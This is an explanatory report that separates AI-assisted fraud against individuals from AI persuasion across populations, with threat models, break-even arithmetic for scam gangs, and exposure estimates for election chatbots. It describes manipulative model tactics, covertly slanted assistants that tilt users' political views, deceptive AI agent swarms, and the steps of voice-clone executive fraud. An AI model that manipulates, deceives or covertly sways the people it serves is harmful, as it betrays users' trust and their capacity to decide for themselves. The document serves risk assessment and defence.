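# Targeted Deception of Individuals and Population-Scale Persuasion as Separate AI Hazards

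## What targeted deception and population-scale persuasion are

Conversational AI systems can change what people believe and do, and this can be used to cause harm in more than one way. *Targeted deception* means causing a chosen person to believe something false so that they do something that harms them or their organisation, such as sending money. Romance scams and calls from a fake chief executive are familiar examples. *Population-scale persuasion* means using true or false claims to shift beliefs or behaviour across a large group, where the total effect matters rather than the effect on any one person. For example, a lobby group might have a chatbot argue with half a million voters about an immigration bill.

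Writers on AI risk often mention targeted deception and population-scale persuasion together, and the two are hard to separate partly because of vocabulary. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted opinions in written conversation more than elite competitive debaters did, and they warned about political campaigns and scams in the same paragraph. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, has separate sections for criminal content and for influence, but both discuss criminals who talk victims out of their money.

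### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes persuasion from two other kinds of influence. Coercion uses means such as a threat of violence, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that aims to change what someone believes or does and that the person can, at least in theory, resist.

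Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative persuasion bypasses or weakens their reasoning. Under the definition El-Sayed and colleagues use, an AI output is manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Manipulation can work without the person's awareness, or openly, by stirring up a fear or desire that overrides their better judgement.

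Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. All manipulation is persuasion, but not all persuasion is manipulation, and not all manipulation is deception. For example, someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a loan may never say anything untrue. Whether a promise of reward is deceptive depends on whether the reward comes.

Rational persuasion is much harder to separate from manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes researchers as divided over how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Someone scoring transcripts can check a false claim against a source, but has to judge whether a warning about a real danger informed a person or frightened them out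 of thinking, and two careful graders may disagree.

### Process harm and outcome harm

The same scheme distinguishes two kinds of harm. *Process harm* occurs when the influence overrides a person's ability to decide for themselves, whatever they go on to do. *Outcome harm* results from the new belief or action. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm. Rational persuasion does not, but it can still lead to outcome harm. For example, a parent persuaded by excellent reasons to serve a nutritious meal may serve it to a child with an allergy that nobody in the conversation knew about.

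Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, build their experiments on these definitions. They add that outcome harm requires the attempt to succeed and the resulting belief or action to run against the target's own interest. A con artist whose victim sees through the trick has therefore caused process harm but no outcome harm. The researchers also treat manipulation as harmful by definition and do not address when rational persuasion does harm. That limit is reasonable for a study of manipulation, but it leaves out part of what makes population-scale persuasion worrying.

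Concentrating on process rather than outcomes has practical advantages. Advice to count calories can help one person and harm another who is already underweight, so El-Sayed and colleagues regard outcomes as hard to judge in general, whereas most people agree that manipulation is wrong. A developer can also observe a model's tactics before release, when there are no real-world outcomes to observe. However, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A developer who counts manipulative tactics and a regulator who looks for harm could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

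### Where the two hazards part company

Fraud is deception in the strict sense because it fails unless the victim believes at least one false thing, for instance that the director is on the line. Most of the scammer's message may still be true: the supplier exists, the invoice number is right, and the director really is travelling. A successful fraud involves both process harm and outcome harm.

Population-scale persuasion has no fixed place in the scheme, because a campaign may deceive people with invented atrocities or rationally persuade them with accurate statistics. The best available evidence suggests that accurate material can account for much of the persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, in which 19 language models argued for set positions on political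 issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and counted about 81% as accurate, using a lenient standard of a score above 50 out of 100. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the strongest predictor of how far opinions moved. Once the researchers controlled for that number, they found no sign that more inaccurate claims meant more persuasion.

The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information, and its persuasiveness did not change significantly. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only about 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy was lower where persuasion was strongest. When the researchers asked a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This kind of persuasion therefore often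 involves false claims but does not seem to depend on them.

There is a respectable argument that persuasion is not a hazard when the statements are true. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the standard view in bioethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people as reasoners, and a campaign that wins a million people over with good evidence looks like democratic politics working well. One reply is that a speaker can say only true things and leave out all the evidence against their position. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among their mechanisms of harmful persuasion and place it in an intermediate band of risk, below outright deception.

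The other reply concerns who has access to the most capable AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues worry that a campaign with such access could beat rivals who have the stronger case. That would harm the contest itself, and so affect people who never spoke to the chatbot as well as those who did. Process harm and outcome harm don't describe this very well, because both concern the person being influenced. Akbulut and colleagues come close to describing it when they note that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to a society, though they concede that their one-to-one experiments only partly address manipulation at that level.

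| | Targeted deception | Population-scale persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain example | An accounts clerk hears the managing director's cloned voice and pays a false invoice | A chatbot campaign gives hundreds of thousands of voters one-sided but mostly true arguments against a housing bill |
| How many people does it address? | One chosen person at a time, though a gang may repeat it many times | A large group |
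| Does it need falsehood? | Yes: the victim has to believe something untrue | No, although falsehood may be present |
| Where does the harm lie? | In one act, complete in itself | In the sum of many small shifts |
| Who notices? | The victim, the employer or the bank, usually once the money has gone | Perhaps nobody: it takes a comparison between groups, or an investigation of the campaign |

The row on numbers is the most likely to mislead, because targeted deception can also harm many people. El-Sayed and colleagues include among their economic harms a criminal who produces personalised scams at scale and costs many people their pensions. This is still targeted deception, since each loss would be just as bad if the criminal had reached nobody else. The harm from population-scale persuasion depends on its combined effect. If a campaign reaches two million voters and changes the vote of one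 in two hundred, it changes 10,000 votes, which could settle a close race even though no single changed vote would have mattered.

Detection differs for the same reason. Fraud takes money from somebody's account, so there is an event to report. The statistics are still poor because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. A voter whose opinion has drifted has no obvious loss to report and may be happy with the new opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could measure the drift only because they had a control group of people who had no persuasive conversation, and such a group is rarely available outside an experiment.

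### What a hazard category contains

Many developers of advanced AI publish safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks the developers track and what they will do about them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A *hazard category* is a heading in a framework that covers one kind of harm, with its threat model, tests, threshold and safeguards.

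A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of who could cause the harm, by what route, and what AI adds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends two ways of building one in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), to be used together. Analysts start from a disaster and ask how AI might help bring it about, and they also start from something a model can do and ask who would misuse it. Tests then measure whether a model can perform the steps where its help would make a difference. A *capability threshold* is the level of measured ability at which a frontier AI framework requires safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse or restricting access.

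Biological weapons illustrate how a threat model connects to a capability threshold, tests and safeguards. One threshold in OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, is a model's ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The novice lacks expertise, so testers have to find out whether the model supplies it. If it does, OpenAI has to put strong safeguards in place before release. If the threat model didn't specify a novice, testers wouldn't know what to test or how much help is too much.

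The Frontier Model Forum looks for risks where AI adds something beyond existing tools, the damage could be severe and large in scale, the path to it is credible, and the effects could be sudden or irreversible. Its 2025 list of domains on which developers were converging covered weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour. The list included neither targeted deception nor population-scale persuasion, and neither fits the criteria well. A single fraud is quick and hard to reverse, but the damage is small compared with a catastrophe. Public opinion may shift on a large scale, but seldom suddenly.

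### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Tests under such a heading can measure three things. *Capability* is what a model can do when someone gives it the task. *Propensity* is how often it does something, such as using manipulative tactics, under given instructions. *Efficacy* is how far its attempts change what people believe or do. King (2026) explains the last two terms similarly in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a plain-language account of Google DeepMind's work.

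Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm. To measure propensity, they count the model's replies that contain any of eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They test the model both with instructions to use such cues and with only a covert goal. To measure efficacy, they compare people who talked to the model with people who read information cards. They call the result *persuasive* efficacy because some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. The two measures were not reliably correlated in their experiments, so an evaluator cannot infer one from the other.

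Which measure matters most depends on the hazard. A fraudster writes the model's instructions, so its behavior under ordinary instructions is weak evidence about fraud. The assessor needs to know what the model can do when a criminal directs it, and whether the safeguards stop it. Ordinary behavior matters more for a chatbot that millions of people consult, because even a slight tendency to push one side would repeat across all their conversations. The choice of cues matters too, since a calm, polite message from a fake finance director might contain none of the eight and still deceive its reader.

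Most frameworks nonetheless set their thresholds by capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this as the most common approach, while acknowledging that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has developers define risk tiers by capability and lets them add propensity. Capability is a weaker proxy for influence risks than for most others. An evaluator can test a model's code by running it, but can measure persuasion only by its effects on people, who respond differently to the same words.

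Current practice does not settle whether one "manipulation" category can cover both targeted deception and population-scale persuasion, or whether each needs its own. Developers writing frameworks, evaluators choosing tests and regulators reviewing the results all have to decide. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical risk analysis, has a single category for persuasion and manipulation and counts a significant shift of opinion as success. That measure suits a political campaign but fits a fake invoice poorly, because the invoice succeeds if the victim pays, whether or not their opinions change.

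## Writing the threat model for fraud against individuals

A threat model for targeted deception can divide the fraud into five steps: choose a target, make contact, build trust or borrow authority, get the victim to take one action, and move the money. In a fake-invoice fraud, for example, the criminal picks a company, reaches an accounts clerk, gives a convincing reason for the payment, gets the clerk to pay, and has a bank account ready to receive the money. The fraud earns nothing if any step fails, so an assessor needs to know which steps hold criminals back today and whether AI makes those steps easier.

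The third link comes in two forms. In romance-baiting, the fraudster builds trust from nothing, which takes weeks. Executive impersonation may take an afternoon, because the fraudster uses the authority of someone the victim already obeys. AI helps the two frauds in different ways.

### Romance-baiting

In romance-baiting, a scammer sends the victim friendly or romantic messages for weeks, then draws them into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these frauds from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with workers whom traffickers have forced into the job. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

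According to the insiders, junior operators message large numbers of strangers and quickly find out what each one does for a living, how they live and whether they have ever invested. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. They message the rest daily for weeks or months, posing as someone attractive and financially successful. Once the victim trusts this persona, the operator has to hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who introduces the fake investment, lets the victim make a small profit and then presses for larger sums. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

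Most of the labour goes into conversation. Gressel and colleagues used insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and numbers confirmed by personnel staff to reconstruct the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, largely from scripts. The other 13% handled the final extraction of money, management, laundering and technical work. The 87% comes from this one division, and the researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites, but the paper's abstract presents the figure as a fact about scam labour in general. Insiders from elsewhere described the same split of roles, so it is plausible that a large majority of staff at other sites also work on conversation, even if the exact share varies.

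From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily in their operations. Operators used it to polish the tone of messages, to translate, and to draft replies from the chat so far. Face-swapping for short video calls was also routine. Fewer than 35% described more automated uses, such as machine-written opening messages or one operator using AI to run several chats at once. Nobody reported a model handling the whole trust-building stage by itself, let alone the whole fraud.

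The result of 34 out of 34 is striking, but the interviewees are not a random sample of the industry, because the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. Operators can also report what they typed into a chatbot far more reliably than how much extra money it brought in. The interviews are therefore good evidence that AI use had become routine in this trade by 2025, but weak evidence about how much harm it had added.

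According to the insiders, the syndicates hadn't gone further mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The models' ability seems to have been a smaller obstacle, since in a seven-day experiment in the same paper, volunteers trusted an AI partner more than a human one. A cost barrier can disappear without any advance in what models can do, once running a model becomes cheaper than keeping a captive worker.

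Police pressure also favours automation, because a compound full of people is easier to find than a rented server. In April 2026 an operation led by Dubai Police, with American and Chinese cooperation, dismantled at least nine scam centres and led to at least 276 arrests, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). Gressel and colleagues expect such raids to speed up automation. If they are right, policing the compounds successfully could increase AI's role in the frauds that remain.

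Across all 145 accounts, syndicates kept the last stage, extracting the money, for experienced people, because a mistake then wastes weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue, although elsewhere in the paper they predict end-to-end automation. The interviews better support the first forecast, but they show what managers were willing to delegate, which may lag well behind what a model could do.

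### Executive impersonation

In executive impersonation, someone poses as a company's leader to get an employee to send money. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (5 November 2026) describes the largest recent case. The Department uses "super intelligence" there for what the indictment calls artificial intelligence. Police arrested the three defendants in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, and extradition requests are pending. The account below consists of unproven allegations.

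ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the group took more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. It allegedly targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would receive an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which the group used AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive then referred the employee to a fake outside lawyer, who eventually said where to send the money.

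The false lawyer deserves as much attention as the cloned voice. An employee who doubts an odd request from the boss would want independent confirmation, which the lawyer appears to provide. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, a commentary on the indictment, that the group generally used the names of real attorneys at real firms, so a quick search would have reassured a careful person. The lawyer could also explain why the deal had to stay secret, which discouraged the employee from asking a colleague. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for these calls.

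Much of this would have worked in 1995. It is hard to say how much the AI contributed, and published accounts differ somewhat on where the group used it. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that AI made the men look and sound like the lawyers as well as the executives, whereas Brinsa describes a member of the group playing the lawyer from a script. *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Justice Department's release, notes that the release does not identify the tools or explain how the imitation worked. Some victims might have paid because of the email and a confident human voice, but the public record is not detailed enough to count them.

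According to Brinsa, an employee of a New York investment bank believed the story in October 2024 and authorised a transfer. The group sought about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped the payment, for reasons the indictment does not give. About a month later, a Rhode Island bank lost roughly $2.68 million to the same scheme. Both employees believed the lie, but only the Rhode Island bank lost money. In the terms of El-Sayed and colleagues, the New York employee suffered process harm without the expected outcome harm. A test that stops once the target believes the lie would score the two cases the same and miss the effect of a payment check.

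### What AI changes at each link

| Link | What AI changes | What stays much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Operators can pursue people whose language they do not speak | The target needs money, or authority over an employer's money |
| Make contact | Opening messages become easier to vary | Mass messaging was already cheap |
| Build trust or borrow authority | A model can draft weeks of conversation; cloning tools can copy a known voice or face | Someone has to devise the cover story and the reason for secrecy |
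| Obtain one act | Little so far in romance-baiting, where senior staff take over; a cloned voice may help in executive impersonation | The victim must be able to pay, and nobody else must stop the payment |
| Move the money | No visible change in either case | The gang needs bank accounts and people who can launder the proceeds |

AI has its clearest effect on the third link, but what it supplies depends on the fraud. It gives a romance-baiting gang cheaper labour and more languages, while an executive impersonator gets a particular person's voice to use as proof of identity. Earlier fraudsters could fake that voice only with a gifted mimic or a bad phone line. The developer of a language model can watch for the first kind of misuse on its own service, but the voice cloning may happen in another company's tool, which the developer never sees. A framework that tests only text conversation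 will therefore cover romance-baiting much better than executive impersonation, even though both are targeted deception.

There is little sign that laundering capacity, the last link, would stop gangs from getting much richer if conversation became cheaper. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that accounts linked to scams laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years. According to Bot Mutiny, one defendant in the November indictment allegedly boasted of having laundered over $400 million in three years. That is about three times what the whole scheme allegedly took, which suggests the defendant also laundered money for others.

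### When an attempt pays

Whether cheaper labour at one link leads to more fraud depends on what the criminals can earn from it. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out much of the relevant economics before modern chatbots existed. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) tries to explain why only a small fraction of people become victims in any year, even though vast numbers neglect basic security. Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, whose total cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so has to earn much more from each. Because wealth is concentrated, most people don't have enough money to be worth targeting.

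In its simplest form, an attempt pays when the chance of success times the loss exceeds the cost of trying:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the target pays, *L* is the amount the criminal gets from a target who pays, and *c* is the cost of one attempt. The model for romance-baiting needs one more term, because senior staff spend time on victims who reach the final stage. If that time costs *h* per victim, and we assume for simplicity that everyone who reaches the final stage pays, the condition becomes *p* × (*L* − *h*) > *c*. An attempt is therefore worthwhile only if *L* exceeds *c*/*p* + *h*.

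Suppose a gang spends $100 on weeks of conversation with each target, and one target in fifty pays. Each success then has to cover fifty conversations, or $5,000. If the final stage costs another $400, the gang loses money on anyone from whom it can take less than $5,400. The inputs in this example and the following table are invented for illustration.

| Who does the talking | Cost of one conversation | Chance of success | Smallest loss that pays |
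|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | $100 | 2% | $5,400 |
| AI, when models are expensive | $150 | 2% | $7,900 |
| AI, when models are cheap | $10 | 2% | $900 |
| AI, cheap and twice as convincing | $10 | 4% | $650 |

When AI is expensive, a gang that cares only about money keeps its human operators, which is roughly the position the insiders described. When the cost of a conversation falls to $10, someone with $2,000 in savings becomes worth weeks of attention. With human operators, that person had too little money to be worth targeting this way. A more convincing model lowers the savings threshold further, though by much less than the fall in cost did. If conversations cost nothing, the threshold would still be $400 because people run the final stage. Automating that stage too would remove most of the remaining threshold.

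Cost can also fall by a larger factor than persuasiveness can rise. A 2% success rate can rise at most fiftyfold, and nobody expects it to reach 100%. The cost of generating text has no such limit in practice. An evaluation that measures only how convincing a model is could therefore show no change from one model to the next while the number of people who are profitable to defraud grew several times over.

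The same inequality also gives the lowest chance of success at which a target is still worth pursuing. Suppose the gang would clear $5,000 from someone after paying for the final stage. It needs at least a 2% chance of success if each conversation costs $100, but only 0.2% if each costs $10, so at the lower cost it can afford to keep talking to people who are ten times less likely to fall for the fraud.

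In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley argues that an absurd story saves the scammer money. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes time, and the scammer loses money on anyone who replies at length and never pays. A ridiculous story about West African riches puts off nearly everyone who would have seen through the fraud later, so the few who answer have in effect selected themselves. Scammers badly need this filter when good targets are rare, because Herley shows that a tenfold fall in the number of good targets can cut the number of victims found by a factor of a thousand.

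Cheap AI conversation would make those mistakes less costly. Scammers could then use more plausible openings, and more sceptics would end up in long conversations with them. This is a prediction from the model. Gressel and colleagues observed the older pattern, in which operators dropped doubtful targets early to save labour.

The November indictment allows a rough check of the arithmetic for executive impersonation. The six victims that ABC News lists lost about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million each. If the remaining victims lost similar amounts, around 24 companies account for the alleged $129 million. Another ABC News report, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), gives the number of targets only as "thousands". With 2,000 targets, the success rate would be about 1.2% and the group could have spent up to $64,500 on each target without losing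 money. With 10,000 targets, the figures fall to about 0.24% and $12,900. An email costs far less than that, and presumably only the employees who answered it received a staged call.

So labour was never the main constraint on this fraud, and AI must matter by raising the chance of success. Suppose, again with invented figures, that preparing an attempt costs $5,000 and that one in a thousand succeeds without a cloned voice. Only companies that could lose at least $5 million are then worth attacking. If a cloned voice raises the success rate to one in two hundred, the minimum falls to $1 million, and many medium-sized firms become worth attacking too. Nobody has published the real success rates with and without cloning, and they are the most important numbers for a threat model of executive impersonation.

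Growth may be smaller than these calculations suggest. People who receive ten warm messages a week from strangers will probably stop answering them, which would lower the chance of success, and several gangs may chase the same savings. On the other hand, a gang with a limited number of human operators saves their hours for the richest and most trusting targets instead of talking to everyone above its break-even point. The real threshold under human labour is therefore higher than $5,400, and the drop when gangs switch to cheap AI is steeper than the table shows.

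### What the official loss figures count

The best official numbers come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first in the series to report AI-related losses separately. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, people filed 22,364 complaints that referred to AI in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. Those complaints made up about 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints filed that year and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses.

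The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Such scams are expensive with or without AI, so the higher average does not show that AI doubles the damage.

The statistics have no separate category for executive impersonation or romance-baiting. An IC3 brochure lists 2025 losses of $8.6 billion for investment fraud, $3 billion for business email compromise and $929 million for confidence and romance fraud. Executive impersonation belongs mostly under business email compromise. Romance-baiting could fall under investment or romance, depending on which part the victim reports, and the investment total also includes frauds without courtship. An assessor who uses the romance figure for romance-baiting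 will probably greatly underestimate the losses.

A more basic weakness of the AI label is that it depends on what the complaint mentions. A victim who saw a strange flicker on a video call may mention AI, but one who spent two months exchanging affectionate messages with an operator who pasted each reply from a chatbot has no reason to. According to iTnews, the FBI itself thinks the AI figures may be too low. In the interviews, every insider asked about AI reported daily use, while only about 7% of investment losses carried the AI label. Investment fraud is a wider category than the frauds the insiders described, but unnoticed AI could easily account for much of the difference.

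The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the Federation's estimate for all online scams and crimes is also about seven times the FBI's total. The Federation seems to have scaled up both numbers to account for victims who never complain. This adjustment doesn't account for victims who complain but never learned that AI was involved.

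The label can also overstate AI's role, since a complaint may mention AI when the fraud would have succeeded anyway with a human translator or an ordinary phone call. A threat model needs to estimate how much money criminals would not have obtained without AI, which neither the $893 million nor the $6.3 billion measures. The official figures do show that fraud is already causing large-scale harm, unlike the biological threats modeled in the same frameworks.

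### Who the criminal is and what they lack

Unlike the novice in the biological threat model, romance-baiting syndicates already have scripts, training and years of practice, so they use AI for labour. The developer should therefore base the threat model on an experienced gang and assess whether an AI model can carry on trust-building conversations for weeks, with little supervision, at a lower cost per paying victim than human operators. The developer can estimate that cost from its own prices and how much human correction the conversations need.

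A second possible actor is a small group working without a scam compound, though there is less evidence for this. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that copies of fake investment sites were cheap and easy to buy, and laundering appears to be available for hire. If a model also handles the conversations with victims, three people in a flat might run a fraud that used to need a compound. None of the interviews describes such a group. It still belongs in the threat model as a possibility, because small groups would be harder to raid and more people would be able to commit this fraud.

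Executive impersonators need to pass as one particular person in a live conversation for long enough to get one payment approved. They don't need to sustain weeks of coherent small talk. An assessor should ask how much a copied voice or face raises the chance of payment compared with a good email and a competent human actor, and should count an attempt as successful only if the money would have left the account.

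## Writing the threat model for shifting beliefs across a population

A campaign to shift beliefs across a population has six parts. It needs an actor with a goal and a channel that can reach many people. Some of those people have to come across the message, some of those who do have to change their minds, and the change has to last until they can act on it. Enough of them then have to act to alter a collective outcome such as a vote. A lobby that wants to defeat a housing bill might advertise a chatbot to voters, persuade a few of those who talk to it, and hope that they still oppose the bill at a referendum a month later.

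A fraudster can profit from one success in a thousand attempts, but a campaign gains almost nothing from persuading a single voter. The threat model therefore has to estimate how many people remain at each step from exposure to changed belief. That number depends heavily on the channel, which could be a campaign's own chatbot, a network of fake accounts, or an assistant that people already use.

### Three routes to an audience

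The simplest channel is a chatbot that a campaign runs openly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections had AI agents exchange text messages with voters. The campaigns supply the material and instructions. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used them anyway so that more voters would feel listened to. Much of this is ordinary canvassing with cheaper labour, and the agents can only converse with voters who reply.

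Networks of automated accounts work differently, because they hide who is speaking. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of swarms of cooperating AI agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. Such a swarm could change people's views without convincing them by argument, because someone who sees forty apparently unconnected neighbours complain about the same policy may conclude that most people dislike it, and drift towards that view. Older bot networks were easier to spot because they repeated the same slogan, whereas these agents could joke, argue and make small concessions. Schroeder and colleagues are warning about where the technology leads, and they say its eventual impact is still open. A follow-up by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, covers the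 risks for democracy and development in Africa.

The remaining route is a slant built into an assistant that people already use. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Anyone who controls a popular assistant's training or hidden instructions could tilt its answers on one subject, for instance by making it describe one party a little more warmly or leave out the best objection to a policy. The actor might be the company, a government that pressures it, or an employee acting alone. A slant can also come from the training data without anyone intending it, with the same effect on voters. A framework that covers only malicious users will miss this route, because here the user is the person being influenced.

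### How many people shift

A simple formula combines the middle links of the chain:

people shifted = *N* × *e* × *d* × *r*

Here *N* is the size of the population and *e* is the share of it exposed to the message. The average effect *d* is the immediate rise in the share of exposed people who hold the view, and *r* is the share of that effect that lasts until the vote. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of realistic values for *d* and *r*. In one experiment, a chatbot raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later, so a little under 40% of the effect lasted.

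Exposure varies much more. In an October 2026 survey of 5,273 US adults, 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Pew Research Center). Of that group, 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote (Lee, 2026, *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, a Korean commentary on the same survey), which comes to about 3% of all adults. General chatbot use is far more common, with about a quarter of Americans using chatbots daily, according to a June report (Pew Research Center, 2026).

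Suppose a region has ten million voters, a conversation has an immediate effect of 10 points, and 40% of that effect lasts. These inputs and the lowest exposure figure in the table are invented for illustration. The other exposure figures come from American research.

| Share exposed | What that share corresponds to | People exposed | People shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A campaign that hardly anyone notices | 10,000 | 400 |
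| 0.9% | Take-up of a paid invitation to chat, in a trial by Chen and colleagues | 90,000 | 3,600 |
| 3.2% | Adults who asked a chatbot how to decide their vote | 320,000 | 12,800 |
| 8% | Adults who used a chatbot for any election information | 800,000 | 32,000 |
| 25% | Adults who use a chatbot every day | 2,500,000 | 100,000 |

The message is equally persuasive in every row, but the result varies by a factor of 250. The bottom rows are too high for a real assistant, because someone who asks for a polling station's opening hours or a soup recipe is unlikely to move 4 points. A slant that has to escape notice would also be weaker than open advocacy. But even a lasting effect of half a point, if it reached every daily user, would shift 12,500 people. That is more than three times as many as the campaign chatbot in the second row shifts with an effect eight times as large.

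The formula leaves out several factors that an assessor has to add by hand. People who agree to chat with a campaign's bot may already lean its way, so the average effect among them can differ from the effect on everyone else. The effects of repeated conversations might add up or wear off, and a rival campaign may cancel part of the shift. The assessor also has to compare the result with the margin of victory. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, while a former abstainer changes it by one. So 3,600 switchers could overturn a lead of less than 7,200 votes, which is enough to change the outcome of a very close race but not of most others.

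### Is exposure or persuasiveness the bottleneck?

Chen and colleagues designed their framework to answer this question. It draws on the political scientist John Zaller's idea that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Laboratory studies mostly measure acceptance, since their participants have already agreed to take part. Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that a chatbot persuaded people about as well as campaign videos did. They then tried to find out what it would cost to get people into such a conversation in ordinary life.

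The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people typed at least one message. Including about 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If every conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, a campaign needs twenty conversations, or about $74, to gain one supporter. Offering people $1 to chat reduced the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated $100 for YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

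That comparison favours chatbots by design. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's experimental effect would survive in the real world, and the median answer was 14%. For the advertisements they used the lowest answer, 1%, but they assumed the chatbot would keep its full experimental effect. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. Chen and colleagues are open about both assumptions, but "$48 to $74 against $100" is misleading without them. A "persuaded voter" in these figures is someone who newly supports a policy, in this case cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, and who may still vote exactly as before.

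The figures on scale are more informative. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the offer of a dollar and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages, or 0.88%. Chen and colleagues extended that rate to 130 million adults, about half the adult population, and the formula then gives

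130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 57,000

where 0.05 is the lasting effect, *d* and *r* combined. At the prices they paid, the whole exercise would cost a little over $4 million, which a national campaign could easily afford. The obstacle was that more than 99% of the people who saw the offer never had a real exchange with the bot. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, although they expected the risk to rise as more people used them.

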